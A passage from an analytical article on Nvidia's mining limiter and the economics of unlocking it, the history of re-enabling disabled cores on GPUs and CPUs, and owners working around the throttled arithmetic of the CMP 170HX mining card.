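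Old software is a longer-lasting problem. The VBIOS on the revised cards set a minimum driver version, but this did not affect RTX 3060 cards already sold. In May 2022, Kryptex was still telling owners of those cards to use driver 470.05 with T-Rex, fourteen months after Nvidia had withdrawn the driver. The minimum was also fixed at manufacture, so it could not exclude drivers in which somebody later found a flaw. A vendor can use updates to raise the minimum permanently, but only if owners install them. A games console maker can withhold online play until they do, but miners needed nothing more from Nvidia after buying the card.

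Miners could test the detector as often as they liked, a weakness that better signing would not have fixed. If the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 100% of full speed, a miner who wanted to find it to within half a percentage point would have 100 possibilities to search. If each test ruled out half of those that remained, seven tests would be enough, taking little more than an hour at ten minutes each. Real thresholds varied with the card and its clock speeds, so lolMiner took longer to find them, but mining programs could run the search unattended while earning money.

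Nvidia could have made the search harder by varying the threshold at random, delaying the slowdown so that miners could not tell what had caused it, or permanently locking a card after repeated detections. All of these would make false detections worse for owners who were not mining. If a detector wrongly flagged one hour of gaming in 100,000, and a gamer played for 500 hours a year, about one gamer in 200 would trip it each year. A slowdown that cleared within a minute would probably go unnoticed, but a permanent lock would ruin thousands of cards for every million sold. Nvidia may have had to accept a lenient penalty in order to put a detector in a product for gamers.

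Ethereum was a favourable case for detection. Its miners could pace their work or mix in another coin, but they could not change Ethash, because the network would have rejected any guess that did not follow its rules, and every guess that followed them needed 64 reads from the same table. Someone who runs a computation for their own purposes can reorder it, split it into smaller pieces or switch to another algorithm that gives an acceptable answer. A detector for that kind of work would have to recognise all the variants its users might think of.

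## What an unlock was worth to miners, and whether the limiter helped gamers

People work harder to remove a lock when they can earn more by removing it. For an Ethereum miner, an unlock was worth the extra mining speed multiplied by the daily income per unit of speed and by the number of days left to mine, minus the cost of any extra electricity. A developer who wrote an unlock could collect only a fraction of that value.

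### One RTX 3080, in mid-2021 and in May 2022

The 10 GB RTX 3080 mined at about 98 MH/s without the limit. Mining income fell as low as $0.05 a day per MH/s in June and July 2021, according to The Cryptonomist. The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 27% in May* (2022) gives miners' total revenue for May 2022 as $969.4 million. AMBCrypto (2022) reported that the network's combined speed peaked at just over a billion MH/s in June. If the network ran at about a billion MH/s in May, miners earned about $0.031 a day per MH/s that month.

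WhatToMine lists the card's power use at full speed as 260 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Drops 22% in Value Over the Past Week* (2022) gives 215 watts for the limited version at 66 MH/s. A straight line through those two points gives estimates of about 220 watts at 70% of full speed and 190 watts at 50%. The table uses average US electricity prices from HotHardware's *Crypto Crashed So Hard It May No Longer Be Profitable To Mine* (2022), which were 13.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021 and 14.47 cents in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) gives the card's average eBay price as $1,685 around the start of July 2021, and Tom's Hardware recorded $899 for May 2022.

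| Date | Speed | Income per day | Electricity per day | Left per day | Months to repay the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 50% | $2.45 | $0.61 | $1.84 | 30 |
| Mid-2021 | 70% | $3.43 | $0.70 | $2.73 | 20 |
| Mid-2021 | 100% | $4.90 | $0.83 | $4.07 | 14 |
| May 2022 | 50% | $1.52 | $0.66 | $0.86 | 34 |
| May 2022 | 70% | $2.13 | $0.76 | $1.37 | 22 |
| May 2022 | 100% | $3.04 | $0.90 | $2.14 | 14 |

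These figures leave out the rest of the computer and are based on constant income, although income was never constant. They are close to a July estimate by TechSpot (2021) that a new card would take 355 days on average to repay its price. At full speed, the payback time was the same on both dates because the card's price and its income after electricity had each fallen by about 47%.

Halving a card's mining speed cut profit by more than half (55% in mid-2021 and 60% in May 2022) because the card still used almost three quarters of the power. But such a limit deters miners least in a boom. Mining income peaked at $0.28 a day per MH/s in mid-May 2021, just before the revised cards went on sale. An RTX 3080 cost about $2,600 that month, and even at half speed it would have earned that back in six and a half months if income had stayed at that level.

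Miners could also sell their cards afterwards, so they only had to earn back the fall in price. Someone who bought a card for $1,685 in July 2021 and sold it for $899 in May 2022 lost $786 on the price. Over 300 days at the mid-2021 rate, the card would have earned about $550 after electricity at half speed and about $820 at 70%. On these figures, the partial unlock turned a loss into a very small profit, before selling fees.

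### What miners gained and what developers could collect

Nobody seems to have counted the limited cards that miners owned, but two estimates of their GPU purchases give a rough range. The market analysis firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs over about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* (2022) divided this by an average card price to get 14.2 million cards, or about 2.4 million a quarter.

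Nvidia had 78.2% of the market in the third quarter of 2021, according to Jon Peddie figures reported by TechPowerUp. If miners bought Nvidia cards in that proportion, and most of those cards were limited during the three quarters from July 2021, miners would have acquired very roughly 1.6 to 5.5 million limited cards in that period.

A typical limited card, such as an RTX 3070, mined at about 60 MH/s when unlocked. Partial unlocks reached about 78% of full speed by May 2022, so the full unlock added only about 13 MH/s, worth $0.41 a day. Miners' revenue fell to $528 million in June, according to The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 45% in June*. That cut income to about $0.018 a day per MH/s. If income stayed at that level until Ethereum mining ended on 15 September, the full unlock was worth about $35 per card before extra electricity costs, or $70 million to $175 million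 for 2 to 5 million cards.

Mining programs often take a small percentage of what their users mine. With a 1% fee, their developers together would have collected about $1.60 per card over the same four months, or $3 million to $8 million in total. The fee applies to all of a card's mining, so only about 35 cents of the $1.60 would have come from the extra speed of a full unlock.

A developer could gain much more by taking users from rivals. According to Wccftech, NiceHash advertised its unlock by telling owners of LHR cards that they could earn more with its software than with any other mining software. Competition for users may explain why rivals released their own versions within days. This gain was large enough to pay a small team for a long time, though far smaller than the miners' combined gain.

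By mid-June 2022, five weeks after the full unlock, an RTX 3080 earned about $0.85 a day after electricity and sold for less than $650 on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a buyer would have needed more than two years to recover the price, but Ethereum mining ended three months later.

### Card prices with and without the limiter

Nvidia wanted the limiter to bring gamers "better prices" as well as more cards, according to PC Gamer. The table shows average eBay prices for a card that Nvidia limited from May 2021 and for two cards that never had a limiter, including AMD's Radeon.

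| Date | RTX 3080 | RTX 3090 (no limiter) | Radeon RX 6800 XT (no limiter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $700 | $1,500 | $650 |
| February 2021 | $1,593 | $2,379 | $1,312 |
| Third week of May 2021 | $2,601 | $3,628 | $1,690 |
| Late June to early July 2021 | $1,685 | $2,580 | $1,304 |
| September 2021 | $1,672 | $2,750 | $1,328 |
| November 2021 | $1,720 | $2,936 | $1,384 |
| May 2022 | $899 | $1,438 | $767 |

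The price of the RTX 3080 fell by 35% between May and early July 2021, compared with 29% for the RTX 3090 and 23% for the Radeon. Tom's Hardware had noticed a similar pattern in early June, when prices had fallen most for the three models that were switching to LHR. But the RTX 3080's price also had more room to fall, because it had been almost four times the list price.

Ethereum mining became much less profitable at the same time. Miners' revenue fell by 53% in June 2021, according to The Block's *Bitcoin and Ethereum miner revenue declined by 42% and 53%*. Compass Mining described miners leaving the network after China banned mining and the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, halved. TechSpot also reported that shortages of memory chips and other parts, along with high shipping costs, would have kept graphics card prices above list even if demand had been low.

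The following months provide a better test because mining income rose again, to more than $0.08 a day per MH/s in November. If the limiter made cards less attractive to miners, the prices of limited cards should have risen less than those of other cards. Between early July and November, prices for the six limited models that Tom's Hardware tracked rose by 2% on average, while those for the RTX 3090 and four AMD cards, which had no limiter, rose by 14%. This is only weak evidence, because the averages cover few models and supply may have changed differently for each. For three of the limited models, the prices also combine older cards without the limiter and newer ones with it.

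Tom's Hardware reported that in November 2021, unlimited versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 tended to cost about 10 to 20% more than limited ones, or roughly $170 to $340 on a card costing around $1,700. The limiter probably saved gamers less than this, because miners who avoided limited cards competed for the remaining unlimited ones, which would have raised their prices and widened the gap. These miners also competed for AMD cards, so gamers who wanted a Radeon may have paid more because of the limiter.

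By early 2022, the price gap had nearly closed, if one forum user's figures are representative. The user, legcramp, saw a difference of $100 on the RTX 3060 Ti and none on the RTX 3080. Those prices seem to predate the full unlock, so falling mining income is a more likely explanation than the unlock.

Prices fell sharply between 1 January and 1 July 2022, both for cards with a limiter and for cards without one. The RTX 3090 fell by 64% and the RTX 3080 by 60%, according to figures that Wccftech (2022) took from Tom's Hardware. The full unlock came in the middle of this period, and the RTX 3080 kept falling, from an average of $899 in May to $707 on 1 July. If the limiter had still been holding prices down by much, removing it should have slowed or reversed the fall. The collapse in mining income could have hidden a small effect.

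No published study seems to have isolated the limiter's effect on prices or availability. Doing so would require separate sales records for the two versions of each card, and supply figures. The available prices suggest that limited cards were perhaps 10% cheaper in late 2021 than they would have been without the limiter. Even with that reduction, an RTX 3080 cost about two and a half times its list price.

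### Who bought the cards

Evidence on miners' share of purchases is even weaker. Jon Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 graphics cards in early 2021, or 25% of the total. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* noted that the model rested on large assumptions and covered only professional miners. The estimate also implies a total market of 2.8 million cards, but Jon Peddie counted 11.47 million shipments in the next quarter. The 25% probably refers only to mid-range and high-end cards. The 700,000 cards are closer to 6% of that next quarter's shipments.

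Tom's Hardware's later estimate of 14.2 million cards equals about 10% of all discrete GPUs shipped from late 2020 to early 2022, including laptop GPUs, or 19% of desktop cards. Neither estimate compares limited cards with unlimited ones, so we can't tell from them whether the limiter left more cards for gamers.

Sales of Nvidia's mining cards, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), offer some indirect evidence. Nvidia had also sold such cards in the previous mining boom. According to an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, Nvidia's managers wanted to capture mining demand while protecting the supply of GPUs for gamers. If the limiter had pushed many miners towards these cards in 2021, sales should have grown once it covered most of the GeForce range.

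| Nvidia's financial quarter | CMP sales |
|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | $155 million |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million |
| February to April 2022 | "Nominal" |

These figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Club386's *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed* and Cryptonewz (2022). CMP sales rose in the quarter when the revised GeForce cards arrived, but then fell by 91% in six months. A drop in mining income cannot fully explain this, because that income recovered in the autumn. Tom's Hardware said miners did not want to pay Nvidia's high prices for CMPs. Miners could also sell a GeForce card to a gamer later, and from August 2021 partial unlocks made even the limited versions more useful for mining.

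CMP sales for the financial year came to $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion for Nvidia's gaming business. Nvidia said nearly all of its desktop RTX 30 shipments were LHR cards by then. It also said it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand, so it may not have known how well the limiter worked.

### Whether a year was long enough

One defence of the limiter is that a lock can succeed even if somebody eventually breaks it, as long as it holds while the restricted feature is most valuable. This can be tested on a limited RTX 3080 that mined from June 2021 until Ethereum mining ended. The table assumes an average income of $0.06 a day per MH/s between the first partial unlock and the full one, since income ranged from about $0.09 in November to less than $0.05 in January. The amounts are before electricity costs.

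| Period | Income at full speed | Speed miners could reach | Income at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to mid-August 2021 | $370 | 50% | $180 |
| Mid-August 2021 to early May 2022 | $1,560 | About 74% | $1,150 |
| Early May to mid-September 2022 | $260 | 100% | $260 |
| Total | $2,190 | | $1,590 |

The limiter reduced the card's potential earnings by about $600, or 27%. When NiceHash released the full unlock, only 12% of the card's potential income was still to be earned. The full unlock added about $60 to what a miner could already earn, while the earlier partial unlocks had added about $370. Miners who used the card's spare capacity to mine a second coin lost less than the amounts in the table.

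The defence is therefore partly right. Delaying the full unlock for almost a year made it nearly worthless to miners, but the lock held at full strength for less than three months. Judging a similar limit by the date of its complete removal would miss most of the damage.

The delay also worked because Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, a date Nvidia did not control. In late 2021, the change had already slipped to the first half of 2022, and Tom's Hardware expected it to slip again. If mining had continued for another year at $0.05 a day per MH/s, the full unlock would have earned the owner of an RTX 3080 about $390 in that year. Prices for some old mining cards jumped in 2026, which showed that hardware can also find a new use after its original market disappears.

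## Turning disabled cores back on

Some of the cores that vendors disable are defective, so owners who turn them back on can't be sure they will work. Miners who removed the mining limiter knew what their cards could do, because it slowed chips that worked perfectly.

### Ways to disable part of a die

GPUs and other processors repeat the same block of circuits many times, and a setting that the chip reads at start-up can disable some of the blocks. The vendor can store that setting in firmware, which an owner may be able to replace, or in a bridge, a small connection on the board or chip package that an owner can make or break by hand. ATI, which AMD later bought, used both methods on the Radeon 9500. *ATI 9500NP / 9800SE Hardmod* (W1zzard, 2004) reports that the position of one resistor limited the number of active units, and that the VBIOS, the card's firmware, had to match that position.

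A laser cut permanently severs a connection, as does blowing a fuse. W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, wrote that AMD normally used fuses on cards for sale and kept the VBIOS method mostly for engineering samples and review cards. But software can override a fuse if the chip copies the fuse's value into a writable register (a small memory cell that controls the hardware).

The table lists the best-known unlocks. The last column gives the share of reported cards or chips on which all the extra units worked.

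| Product | Active units as sold | Units on the die | Full unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon 9500 (2002) | 4 pipelines | 8 | 25 to 60%, by owners' guesses |
| GeForce 6800 (2004) | 12 pipelines, 5 vertex units | 16 and 6 | 25% |
| Phenom II X3 (2009) | 3 cores | 4 | About a third |
| Radeon HD 6950 (2010) | 1,408 shaders | 1,536 | 97% |
| Radeon R9 Fury (2015) | 3,584 shaders | 4,096 | No count |

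### Radeon 9500 and GeForce 6800

The Radeon 9500 was sold with half as many working pixel pipelines, the units that computed the colour of each pixel, as the Radeon 9700. The other half were on the die but disabled, although AnandTech had reported in October 2002 that they were physically absent. Owners turned them on, at first by altering the board and later with a modified driver. Depending on its memory, a converted card became the equivalent of a 9500 Pro or a 9700. At the same clock speed, it could draw up to twice as many pixels per second, though games limited by memory would have gained less.

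According to the *Radeon 9500 mod thread* on AnandTech's forum, ATI mixed chips that had bad pipelines with fully working chips on which it had disabled four pipelines. Nobody seems to have measured how often turning the pipelines back on worked, but the thread put the success rate at around 60%, and users of Tom's Hardware's forum guessed 25 to 50% in *Radeon 9500 and softmodding* and about half in *Radeon 9500 or 9800se*. If the modified driver failed on a card, altering the board did not help, because both methods enabled the same faulty pipelines.

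In autumn 2004 Nikolajchuk, who had written the SoftQuadro patch, updated RivaTuner so that it could turn on the GeForce 6800's disabled units. The first version with this feature could remove only locks that Nvidia had applied in software, and fewer than one card in ten unlocked successfully, according to TweakPC's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 15.1*. The next version could also override locks that Nvidia had set in the hardware.

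humppa, in *Neuer Rivatuner RC15.2*, quoted Nikolajchuk's results for 20 test cards. Five unlocked fully and two not at all, although the owner of those two had not tried the pipelines and vertex units separately. (Vertex units calculate the positions of the corners of 3D shapes.) On 12 cards only the extra vertex units worked, and on one only the extra pipelines. The pipelines therefore worked on six cards, and at least two of those were an engineering sample and a reference card, which ordinary buyers could not get.

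On the 12 cards with working vertex units and defective pipelines, Nvidia had good reason to turn off the pipelines but probably turned off the vertex unit only to make the card match others of its model.

humppa's own card went from 2,567 to 3,655 points in the benchmark 3DMark05. That gain of 42% is suspicious, because the card had gained only a third more pipelines and a fifth more vertex units at the same clock speed. The driver or another setting may have changed as well. Washoe, in *Unlocking the GeForce 6800*, quoted more modest results from the website FiringSquad, which measured gains of 5 to 10% in Far Cry and 5 to 8% in The Chronicles of Riddick, but no clear gain in Pacific Fighters. Even with every pipeline active, the card had too little memory, and too slow a connection to it, to match the more expensive GeForce 6800 GT.

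### Radeon HD 6950

AMD sold the first Radeon HD 6950 cards with the lock in the VBIOS. Within weeks of the launch, owners were replacing that VBIOS with the HD 6970's, which turned on 9% more shaders, the small arithmetic units that had by then replaced separate pixel and vertex units. W1zzard found that the extra shaders improved performance on their own, and that the card matched an HD 6970 once it also ran at the same clock speeds.

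By 28 March 2011, W1zzard had collected results for 696 cards. The unlock worked on 672 of them, produced rendering errors on 23 and did nothing on one. Owners chose whether to report, and their stability tests surely varied, but a rate this high is hard to explain unless nearly all the disabled shaders worked. The replacement VBIOS also raised the clock speeds, so some of the 23 failures may not have involved bad shaders.

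The new VBIOS did not raise the card's power limit, so the card slowed down in a demanding test. Raising the limit by 20% increased power consumption from 202 to 252 watts, above the card's specified 225 watts, but W1zzard considered this safe. The memory was a bigger concern because some owners reported damage to it after continued use of the HD 6970's VBIOS, according to *Radeon HD 6950 shader unlock instructions*. Others then changed only the shader count in their original VBIOS, which kept the memory at its original settings but gave up the higher clock speeds.

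### Radeon R9 Fury

AMD locked the R9 Fury's disabled cores in hardware but left the lock writable. The card had 56 of the chip's 64 compute units (blocks of 64 shaders each) active, and AMD usually disabled two in each of the chip's four groups. In *CUINFO v1.6*, tx12 published a tool that read which units were off.

The positions of the disabled units gave owners a clue to whether the units worked. A vendor that disables healthy units can choose the same places on every chip, but defects can appear anywhere. On one owner's card, seven of the eight disabled units were in the usual places and one was not, and tx12 concluded that the odd one had failed. Two of every 16 places were usual ones, so a single defect at a random position would fall in one of them about one time in eight. A regular pattern was therefore encouraging but not a guarantee, as tx12 warned. Owners with an irregular pattern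 could still try unlocking only four units, which gave 3,840 shaders.

DVHardware reported that unlocking an overclocker's card raised its score in a 3DMark test from 6,237 to 6,756 points before any overclocking. The score rose 8%, while a full unlock increases the number of shaders by 14%. A user in *Flashing Fury to Fury X*, who did not own the card, had read that games rarely gained more than 5%. AMD was also beginning to cut units off with a laser, though Wccftech's *Some ASUS Radeon R9 Fury ‘STRIX’ Graphic Cards Can Be Unlocked* (2015) reported that some ASUS cards still unlocked fully that December.

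### A fourth core on the Phenom II

AMD's Phenom II X3 was a four-core processor with one core switched off. In February 2009 a Korean enthusiast found that an overclocking feature on some motherboards turned it back on, according to TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* (2009). The unlock made a $135 chip resemble one that cost $190. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* reports test results that the motherboard maker ASRock provided. Roughly a third of the chips unlocked and were stable, a third unlocked but were unstable, and a third did not unlock.

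Tom's Hardware also tried three X3 chips, and only the one ASRock had picked for the purpose unlocked. A second chip, from the same week and production series, did not. TechRadar's *How to unlock the Phenom's fourth core* said batch 0904 would work, but the 0904 chip that Tom's Hardware had bought from a shop failed. Tom's Hardware did unlock all three of its Phenom II X4 810 chips, on which AMD had disabled 2 MB of cache instead of a core.

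The successful X3 ran an hour-long stress test at 3.3 GHz with three cores, but only at 3.2 GHz with four. The fourth core still increased computing capacity by about 29% for work that divides perfectly among the cores, but a program that used only one core would run 3% slower.

AMD said publicly that the attention was good for sales and that it had no plans to stop the practice. One motherboard maker, however, said AMD was pressing it to update its firmware, and Gigabyte said AMD's latest microcode, the low-level code a processor loads at start-up, disabled the unlock. The same microcode fixed other problems, including a reported fault that caused random reboots, so owners who kept the old firmware went without those fixes. ASRock planned to offer both versions, according to Tom's Hardware.

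### Why success rates varied

The share of a cheaper model's chips that are healthy depends on how many defective chips the factory produces and how many orders the model gets. Suppose a factory makes 100 dies, 30 of them with one bad core, and has orders for 60 chips of the cheaper model. It can use the 30 defective dies and disable a core on 30 perfect ones, so buyers can unlock half of the cheaper chips. If production improves until only 10 dies are defective and orders stay the same, buyers can unlock 50 of the 60. The odds of unlocking a given model can therefore change a lot from one month to the next.

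ATI's Radeon X800 GTO² had 12 of its 16 pipelines active, and only the VBIOS locked the other four. TechPowerUp's *X800 GTO and GTO² to X850 XT Mod* reported no known cards with a defective pipeline. In January 2006, buyers began to receive cards with all 16 already active. Sapphire, the manufacturer, said ATI had relaxed its rules. ATI evidently had not needed the model to sell damaged chips.

Bad units in a graphics card usually cause visible errors, such as the checkerboard patterns seen on the Radeon 9500. In Guru3D's *GeForce 6800 GS 256 MB (AGP)* (2005), the reviewer turned on four extra pipelines and could still run benchmarks, although the image was corrupted. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that an unlock worked, because a faulty unit can produce wrong pixels quickly.

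Processor faults can take longer to appear. The X3 that Tom's Hardware unlocked completed all its benchmarks, then froze a few minutes into the stress test and restarted with only three cores. Changing a motherboard setting fixed that. In *Easy guide to unlock AMD Phenom II CPU*, the tester got two of four chips stable and suggested slightly more voltage or a slower internal connection for difficult ones. Some disabled units therefore work but are too slow or too demanding to meet the product's specification. For someone doing calculations, the danger is a core that seems to run normally but occasionally returns a wrong number with no visible error.

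### New firmware but no new cores

Some conversions that owners call unlocks don't turn any disabled cores back on. *Radeon 9550 to 9600 Bios Mod* (W1zzard, 2004) describes an early one, which raised the clock speed of a card that had no disabled pipelines. Owners of the Radeon RX Vega 56 and RX 5700 later installed the VBIOS of the next model up, which raised the cards' power limits and allowed higher clock speeds. In some games the cards came close to the performance of the more expensive models, but their disabled compute units appear to have stayed off.

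Both kinds of conversion make games faster, so speed alone cannot distinguish them. The reported number of shaders is better evidence, but it can be wrong. Older versions of GPU-Z, a program that identifies graphics cards, showed 1,600 shaders on a converted HD 6950, more than the die contained. A more reliable test is to run a program whose speed is limited by arithmetic at a fixed clock speed. The program should speed up roughly in proportion to the number of units.

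Olšan's *Odemykání GPU je zpět* describes core unlocks as long past, with later exceptions on AMD's Hawaii, Fiji (R9 Fury) and Polaris (RX 460, 2016) chips. Fuses and laser cuts that software could not override ended most unlocking, and signed VBIOS files made it harder to change settings stored there. More recently, however, people have re-enabled extra units on a mining card built from A100 dies.

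### How Intel moved a limit into silicon

Intel's removal of AVX-512 from its Alder Lake processors shows the difference between hiding a unit and fusing it off. AVX-512 is a set of instructions that process 512 bits at once, such as sixteen 32-bit numbers. Most of these processors, launched in November 2021, combined fast cores that had the circuits for AVX-512 with smaller cores that did not. A program that used AVX-512 could crash if the operating system moved it to a small core. Intel therefore announced that it would fuse the feature off on every Alder Lake chip, including any with only fast cores.

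In *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*, Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) got AVX-512 working on an ASUS motherboard by turning off the small cores and selecting an option in the board's firmware. Intel had apparently hidden the option in the firmware it supplied to motherboard makers, and several of them had found it. AVX-512 did not seem to overload the chip, since power consumption peaked at 233 watts, below the processor's limit of 241.

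The AVX-512 circuits worked on the chips Cutress and Frumusanu tested, but they might not work on others. The two explained that Intel no longer had to validate AVX-512 on retail chips once it had removed the feature from the official list. A buyer could therefore receive a chip with defective AVX-512 circuits, much like the owner of a GeForce 6800 with a bad pipeline.

Intel first responded with new microcode that disabled AVX-512. Owners could avoid it by keeping their existing firmware, as Klotz pointed out in *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs*. MSI, a motherboard maker, then released firmware that restored the option, and Intel began disabling AVX-512 in the chip itself. TechPowerUp's *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022) reported the change on 3 March, four months after the launch, and speculated that Intel was preparing for a new range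 of workstation processors. Intel confirmed that it had not fused off AVX-512 on "certain early Alder Lake desktop products" but planned to do so from then on.

New firmware could not restore AVX-512 on chips that had it fused off. Anyone who kept the old software could still unlock chips sold before the fusing, as with the first RTX 3060 cards.

### Unlocks that Intel sold

Intel has also tried selling access to disabled features. In September 2010 it offered a $50 card with a code for the Pentium G6951, according to *Intel release CPU upgrade cards* (Goodhead, 2010). The code increased the processor's cache from 3 to 4 MB and turned on hyperthreading, which lets each core work on two streams of instructions at once. The buyer installed a program, entered the code and restarted the computer.

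Intel extended the offer to three more models in 2011, although TechRadar later wrote that it covered only one. The upgrade gave these models a higher clock speed and possibly more cache, according to *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models* (Vättö, 2011). CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program* cited an expected gain of 10 to 23%. Intel called the reception of the first trial "generally positive". One computer builder told CRN that the upgrades could bring in new revenue, while another could not imagine presenting them to a customer as a benefit. Reviewers and enthusiasts were hostile, and Intel soon dropped the scheme.

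Intel returned to the idea with Intel On Demand, for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once or by usage to turn on circuits that speed up tasks such as encryption and moving data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the main complaint was that buyers would be paying twice for hardware they already had. Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors did not offer the service.

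Unlike a vendor of ordinary cut-down products, one that sells unlocks cannot use dies with defects in the optional part or permanently disable that part with a fuse, because any buyer might later pay for it. It needs a lock that only paying customers can open. No public method of getting Intel's upgrades without paying seems to have appeared, but few people had much reason to look for one. The Pentium upgrade cost only $50, and the On Demand customers were companies that bought servers from Intel's partners.

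## The mining card built from A100 chips

The CMP 170HX was the flagship of the mining cards Nvidia sold alongside its limited GeForce range. It went on sale on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It uses the same GA100 die as the A100, then Nvidia's top AI accelerator. Nvidia restricted the mining card's arithmetic, memory and connections so heavily that it was nearly useless for AI. By 2023 owners had found a way around one of these limits, and in 2026 they removed most of the others.

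### What Nvidia cut and what it left alone

Most measurements of the card as sold come from *All GB/s without FLOPS* by niconiconi (2023), who bought one for about $500 to run electromagnetic simulations.

| | A100 | CMP 170HX as sold |
|---|---|---|
| Active SMs, of 128 on the die | 108 | 70 |
| Single-precision speed with FMA | 19.5 TFLOPS | 0.39 TFLOPS |
| Double-precision speed with FMA | 9.7 TFLOPS | 0.18 TFLOPS |
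| Memory | 40 or 80 GB | 8 or 10 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,555 GB/s (40 GB version) | 1,493 GB/s |
| PCIe connection | Version 4.0, 16 lanes | Version 1.0, 4 lanes |
| NVLink | Yes | No |

One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second with fractional numbers. Single precision stores each number in 32 bits and double precision in 64. The FMA (fused multiply-add) instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, and most numerical code depends on it. NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between GPUs and is much faster than PCIe.

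The missing SMs account for little of the loss in arithmetic speed. Each SM has 64 single-precision units, and each unit can complete one FMA per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. At 1.41 GHz, 70 SMs should reach 70 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion operations per second, or 12.6 TFLOPS. The card reached about 1/32 of that, and Nvidia had cut double precision by a similar factor. In standard stress tests the card drew only about 60 of its rated 250 watts, and niconiconi at first suspected a hardware fault.

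Nvidia applied the limits at several layers. In 2023 outsiders could not tell whether fuses or firmware limited the arithmetic and the PCIe speed. Nvidia disabled 12 of the 16 PCIe lanes by leaving their small capacitors off the board. It also left out the parts for NVLink, although the board still had the contacts for its connector. Otherwise the board was almost identical to that of the 40 GB A100, and niconiconi used leaked A100 circuit diagrams to repair a broken mining card.

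These restrictions did not slow Ethereum mining much. Mining uses integer arithmetic, which Nvidia did not throttle. Ethereum's table fitted in the card's memory, and little data had to cross PCIe during mining. Each guess reads 8,192 bytes from memory, so the card's bandwidth of 1,493 GB/s allows at most 182 MH/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* reported 164 MH/s, or 90% of that limit.

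An AI model, by contrast, spends most of its calculation multiplying matrices, which takes long runs of multiplications and additions. GPUs since 2017 have had special units for this, called tensor cores, but niconiconi saw no benefit from turning them on. Memory was another obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 GB for its parameters alone. If every layer of a larger model were split between two cards, they would have to exchange 80 MB at a time for a long prompt, over a connection that carried 0.85 GB/s. Each exchange would take about a tenth of a second, so one exchange per layer in an 80-layer model would add more than seven seconds.

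Nvidia had an easier task here than with Lite Hash Rate, because it knew buyers wanted the card for one job and could restrict whatever that job did not use. The restriction therefore did not depend on a detector that buyers could fool. It also fits McAfee's condition for a profitable damaged product, because it removed almost all of the card's usefulness for AI while taking almost nothing from miners.

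### Avoiding the throttled instruction

Nvidia throttled FMA but not separate multiplications and additions. A program that performs the two steps separately needs two instructions instead of one, so it can reach at most half of 12.6 TFLOPS. niconiconi measured 6.29 TFLOPS, 16 times the throttled speed. The review describes this as a milder throttle because a diagnostic program reported twice as many arithmetic units as the card has. Based on the correct number, the separate instructions were running at full speed.

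How much an owner gained by avoiding FMA depended on how many operations a program performed for each byte it read from memory. In tests, the memory delivered about 1,355 GB/s. At 0.39 TFLOPS, the card could keep up with its memory only if a program performed at most about 0.29 operations per byte. Without FMA, that limit rose to about 4.6.

niconiconi's own electromagnetic simulation needed 0.25 operations per byte, so the throttle never affected it. FluidX3D, a program that simulates the flow of fluids, needs about 1.7. It updated 2,276 million cells per second with FMA and 7,684 million without, which was 90% of the speed of a real A100. For this one kind of work, a $500 card nearly matched an accelerator that cost many times more.

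Few other programs were as easy to change. Many come with prebuilt libraries written around FMA, which users cannot simply rebuild. Using a separate multiply and add also rounds the result twice instead of once, which can spoil a calculation that relies on the extra accuracy. The change also slowed double-precision work from 0.18 to 0.095 TFLOPS.

AI programs gained less than fluid simulations. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, ran a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the card. Avoiding FMA made some compressed versions of the model read prompts up to 2.3 times as fast, but did not speed up the uncompressed ones. Even then, the card read prompts at only 14 to 45% of the speed that Xing had calculated for 70 working SMs. With the compressed versions, it wrote answers at 50 to 78% of the calculated speed, since writing depends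 more on memory bandwidth. Xing attributed the shortfall to the software's inability to use the tensor cores. PyTorch, the framework in which developers build most AI models, was too large to rewrite by hand.

This partial unlock left every limit in place, but it gave owners some of the results of removing them, much as miners had managed by mining a second coin alongside the first.

### A flaw in signed firmware

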